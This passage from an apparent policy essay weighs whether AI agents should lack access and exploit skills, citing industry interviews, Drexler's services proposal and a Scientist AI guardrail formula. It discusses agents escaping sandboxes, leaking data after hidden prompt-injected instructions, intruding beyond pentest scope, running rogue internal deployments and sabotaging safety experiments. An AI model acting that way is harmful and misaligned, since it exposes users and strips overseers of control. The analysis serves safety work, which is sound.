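The main danger in this work is that the agent reveals something it is allowed to read, perhaps because a document contains hidden instructions. The formula does not cover this because the access is sanctioned, and removing access skills would not prevent it. An operator can reduce the danger by giving the agent no way to send messages outside the company.

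Coding is harder to classify because programmers routinely handle permissions and keys. In a disposable sandbox, though, the agent can have root from the start, so it gains nothing by raising its permissions there, and the operator deletes the environment afterwards. If the operator also keeps keys out and closes the network, the agent can escape only by exploiting a flaw, so removing exploit skills would do some good.

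The operator must still decide what leaves the sandbox. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, those whose agents could write to a system ran rule-based checks in a sandbox before the work went into production. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and it confined that exploration to sandboxes with rigorous automated checks.

### Jobs that depend on restraint

An agent for general computer use operates a person's browser and desktop. Rescorla notes that such an agent can control the browser as if it were the user at the keyboard. It is logged in to the user's email, bank and employer's systems, and it can reset most other passwords through the email account. The job requires logging in to websites, so removing that skill would eliminate nearly all of the agent's value.

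The operator could provide a separate browser profile with only the accounts needed for the task, and could require the user's approval for payments and password changes. But users want these agents because they can move between accounts, and any web page the agents read may contain an attacker's instructions. The operator therefore has to rely mainly on the agents' restraint. The loss for any one user may be small, but a popular agent has millions of users, all exposed to the same weaknesses.

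In operations, an agent without exploit skills could still make most repairs, but one that couldn't handle credentials would fail at many, as in the invented case. A company can also redesign the job. One team in Pan and colleagues' study used an agent that only read information about the live system and wrote bug reports for engineers. At another, the agent recommended a repair and an engineer carried it out. An agent in either role has no need to take access, but an engineer must spend time on every outage. The study's interviews date from 2025, and as agents have improved, companies have more reason to let them finish repairs without waiting for an engineer.

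If an agent makes the repair itself, it needs restraint, and its operator also needs to limit L. The billing company could let the agent add columns but keep the company's backups in an account that no agent can enter. If the agent misjudged whether the administrator key was meant for the job, the company would lose a few hours of work but not its customers' data.

Removing access skills is even less feasible for penetration testing, because breaking in is what the client pays for. The agent can learn which machines belong to the client from an exclusion list in its instructions, but only a network barrier stops it from reaching others. All four intrusions that Anthropic found happened during such exercises, over an internet connection that should have been closed. But some testing has to take place over the open internet, where the agent must respect the limits on its own.

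A company can split incident response between two agents. One could read the logs without access skills or credentials. The other could use an administrator's powers to cancel and replace the stolen keys, and its restraint would matter for as long as it had those powers.

An agent that does AI research needs to start jobs on a cluster, but it seldom needs to raise its permissions. A quota enforced by the scheduler limits how much computing the agent can use, and a model without exploit skills would be less able to get around the quota. But an agent that trains models can do harm within its permissions. It could weaken a safety experiment, or train a filtered model on the material the developer left out.

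The stakes are highest inside the companies that build the strongest models. Anthropic's risk report rates catastrophic harm as less likely through outside customers' use than through the company's own use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It focuses on rogue deployments, in which agents run on a developer's machines outside the developer's control. Such a deployment would need computing power and credentials, which research agents already have. A quota limits how much computing an agent can waste, but nobody can put a comparable limit on the harm from a sabotaged safety experiment.

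### One general model for nearly everything

The table is based on the assumption that a company can choose whether its model has access skills. In practice, most companies buy a general model that has them, even for jobs where they are no use. Nearly all of the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, the survey Staufer was commenting on, rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The Index covers 30 prominent products from developers worth over a billion dollars, so it is weak evidence about small companies' agents. But Pan and colleagues found the same preference among the 20 teams they interviewed, 17 of which used closed models from leading developers.

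The teams tried the most powerful models they could get and chose the one that did best on their own work, because the cost of running it was negligible next to the cost of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. Fourteen of the 20 teams used the models without further training, because training took a lot of effort and they would have had to repeat it whenever the developer released a new version. A company that wanted a customer-service model without access skills would also have to repeat its training with every release.

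A separate filtered model would cost far more. Rescorla puts the cost of initially training AI models at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The invented web shop gained $40,000 a year from removal before it tightened its permissions. At that rate, a filtered model that cost $100 million to train would need 2,500 such shops to pay for itself in a year. Once the shops tightened their permissions, they would no longer gain from removal, so adding more of them would not cover the training cost.

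A developer may be able to make a restricted version of a model without a second training run. With the modular pretraining that Roland and colleagues tested, it could train one model and switch off the cybersecurity module for customers who don't need it. Unlearning is another option that takes little compute, as long as the weights stay private. The developer would still have to test and maintain every version, and neither method has removed the ordinary ability to use a password.

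Using a smaller model is simpler than removing skills from a larger one, because most small models are already much worse at writing exploits. They are also cheaper. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of the agents for which they had an answer used more than one model, and one of the interviewed teams sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money. But of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, the small ones chose needlessly powerful tools most often. A company that switches to a small model may therefore lower s but raise p. The switch is worthwhile if the agent has no powerful tools to choose from, but not if it has administrator rights.

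The economic objection is convincing about what companies will buy. That choice matters less for their safety in customer service or document analysis, where narrow permissions leave a general model little to misuse. It matters more where permissions have to be wide, but a model without access skills would be inadequate for those jobs. Sandboxed coding is the main exception, because the job doesn't require exploit skills, but a model that has them might exploit a flaw in the sandbox's own software. A coding model without those skills would therefore be worth having if it were otherwise as good.

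### Proposals for narrower systems

Some researchers argue against building general agents at all. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each built for particular tasks such as translation or engineering design. The collection would be general, but no single service would need every skill. Drexler argues that people value AI systems for what they do, so general agents would offer "no compelling value" over a set of services that could include one for developing new services.

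Drexler writes that developers can keep a service narrow by limiting the information it receives, training it on a focused curriculum, or distilling a large model into a smaller one that holds less information. They can then combine narrow services for complex work. For the billing repair, one service might read the error log, another might identify the missing permission, and a third might change the table. Each could be tested alone. Other services could check the results, though Drexler stresses that these checks depend on using different systems, since copies of one model may make the same mistake.

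Companies have adopted part of this design, and so far have found it easier to restrict what a model is allowed to do than to limit its skills. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 used structured workflows in which people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. But the teams mostly used general models inside those workflows. One team trained its own model for maintaining infrastructure, but did so to save money, since it already owned the processors and had a large volume of work.

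Drexler also acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that interactions between services might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. For access skills, the weak point is the service that changes the table, since it must hold or obtain the right to change it, no matter what the other services lack.

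In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its tendency to pursue goals, and its intelligence. These correspond loosely to permission, propensity and capability. They argue that a system needs all three to pose loss-of-control dangers, so removing any one would prevent most of them. A narrow agent has limited intelligence because its developer trained it on a restricted dataset or distilled it from a general model. They think such agents might be safe to operate if the limits are tight enough, though several could still collude.

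Their main proposal, Scientist AI, removes the pursuit of goals instead. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence, and would take no actions of its own. Unlike a system with capabilities removed, it might know a great deal about privilege escalation, because it has to predict what intruders and other agents will do.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the formal argument for its safety a year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The training data would separate the fact that somebody made a claim from the claim itself, so that the system learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to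 underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are rare among the possible ones, and training does not favor them.

The proof depends on unfinished parts. The paper states what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, adds in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on the predictor. An agent that repairs outages with the predictor's help would be one of these larger agents.

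The predictor could still act as a guardrail for another agent by estimating the harm from each proposed action. The rule compares acting with doing nothing. If a is the probability of harm if the agent acts and b is the probability if it doesn't, the guardrail blocks the action when

ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b)) > α,

where ln is the natural logarithm and α is a threshold that the operator sets. In the billing repair, suppose b is 0.5%. With no record that anyone approved the administrator key for this job, the guardrail might put a at 2%, which makes the left side about 1.4. With a ticket that approves it, a might be 0.6%, and the left side is about 0.2. A threshold of 1 would block the unapproved use and allow the approved one. These probabilities are invented too, and a real guardrail would have to get them roughly right from whatever tickets and procedures it could read. If the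 team had approved the key aloud and written nothing down, the repair would stop.

Such a guardrail lowers s in the expected loss, because the agent may still try to use the key but the attempt fails. It could therefore protect against a model that waits for an opportunity, provided the guardrail detects the danger when the opportunity arises. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so adding one to a powerful agent would not be cheap.

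General agents have the greatest advantage in work that nobody has defined in advance. Rescorla describes general models as having many capabilities "baked in", so a company can often assign a new task by supplying the tools and some directions. Drexler answers that a development service could build whatever new service the task requires. That may be reasonable for a job that will recur thousands of times, but it is less attractive during an unfamiliar outage, when the company needs the repair before anyone could build and test a specialist system. A narrow system could handle the web shop's million emails, because the shop would know beforehand what the system had to be able to do.
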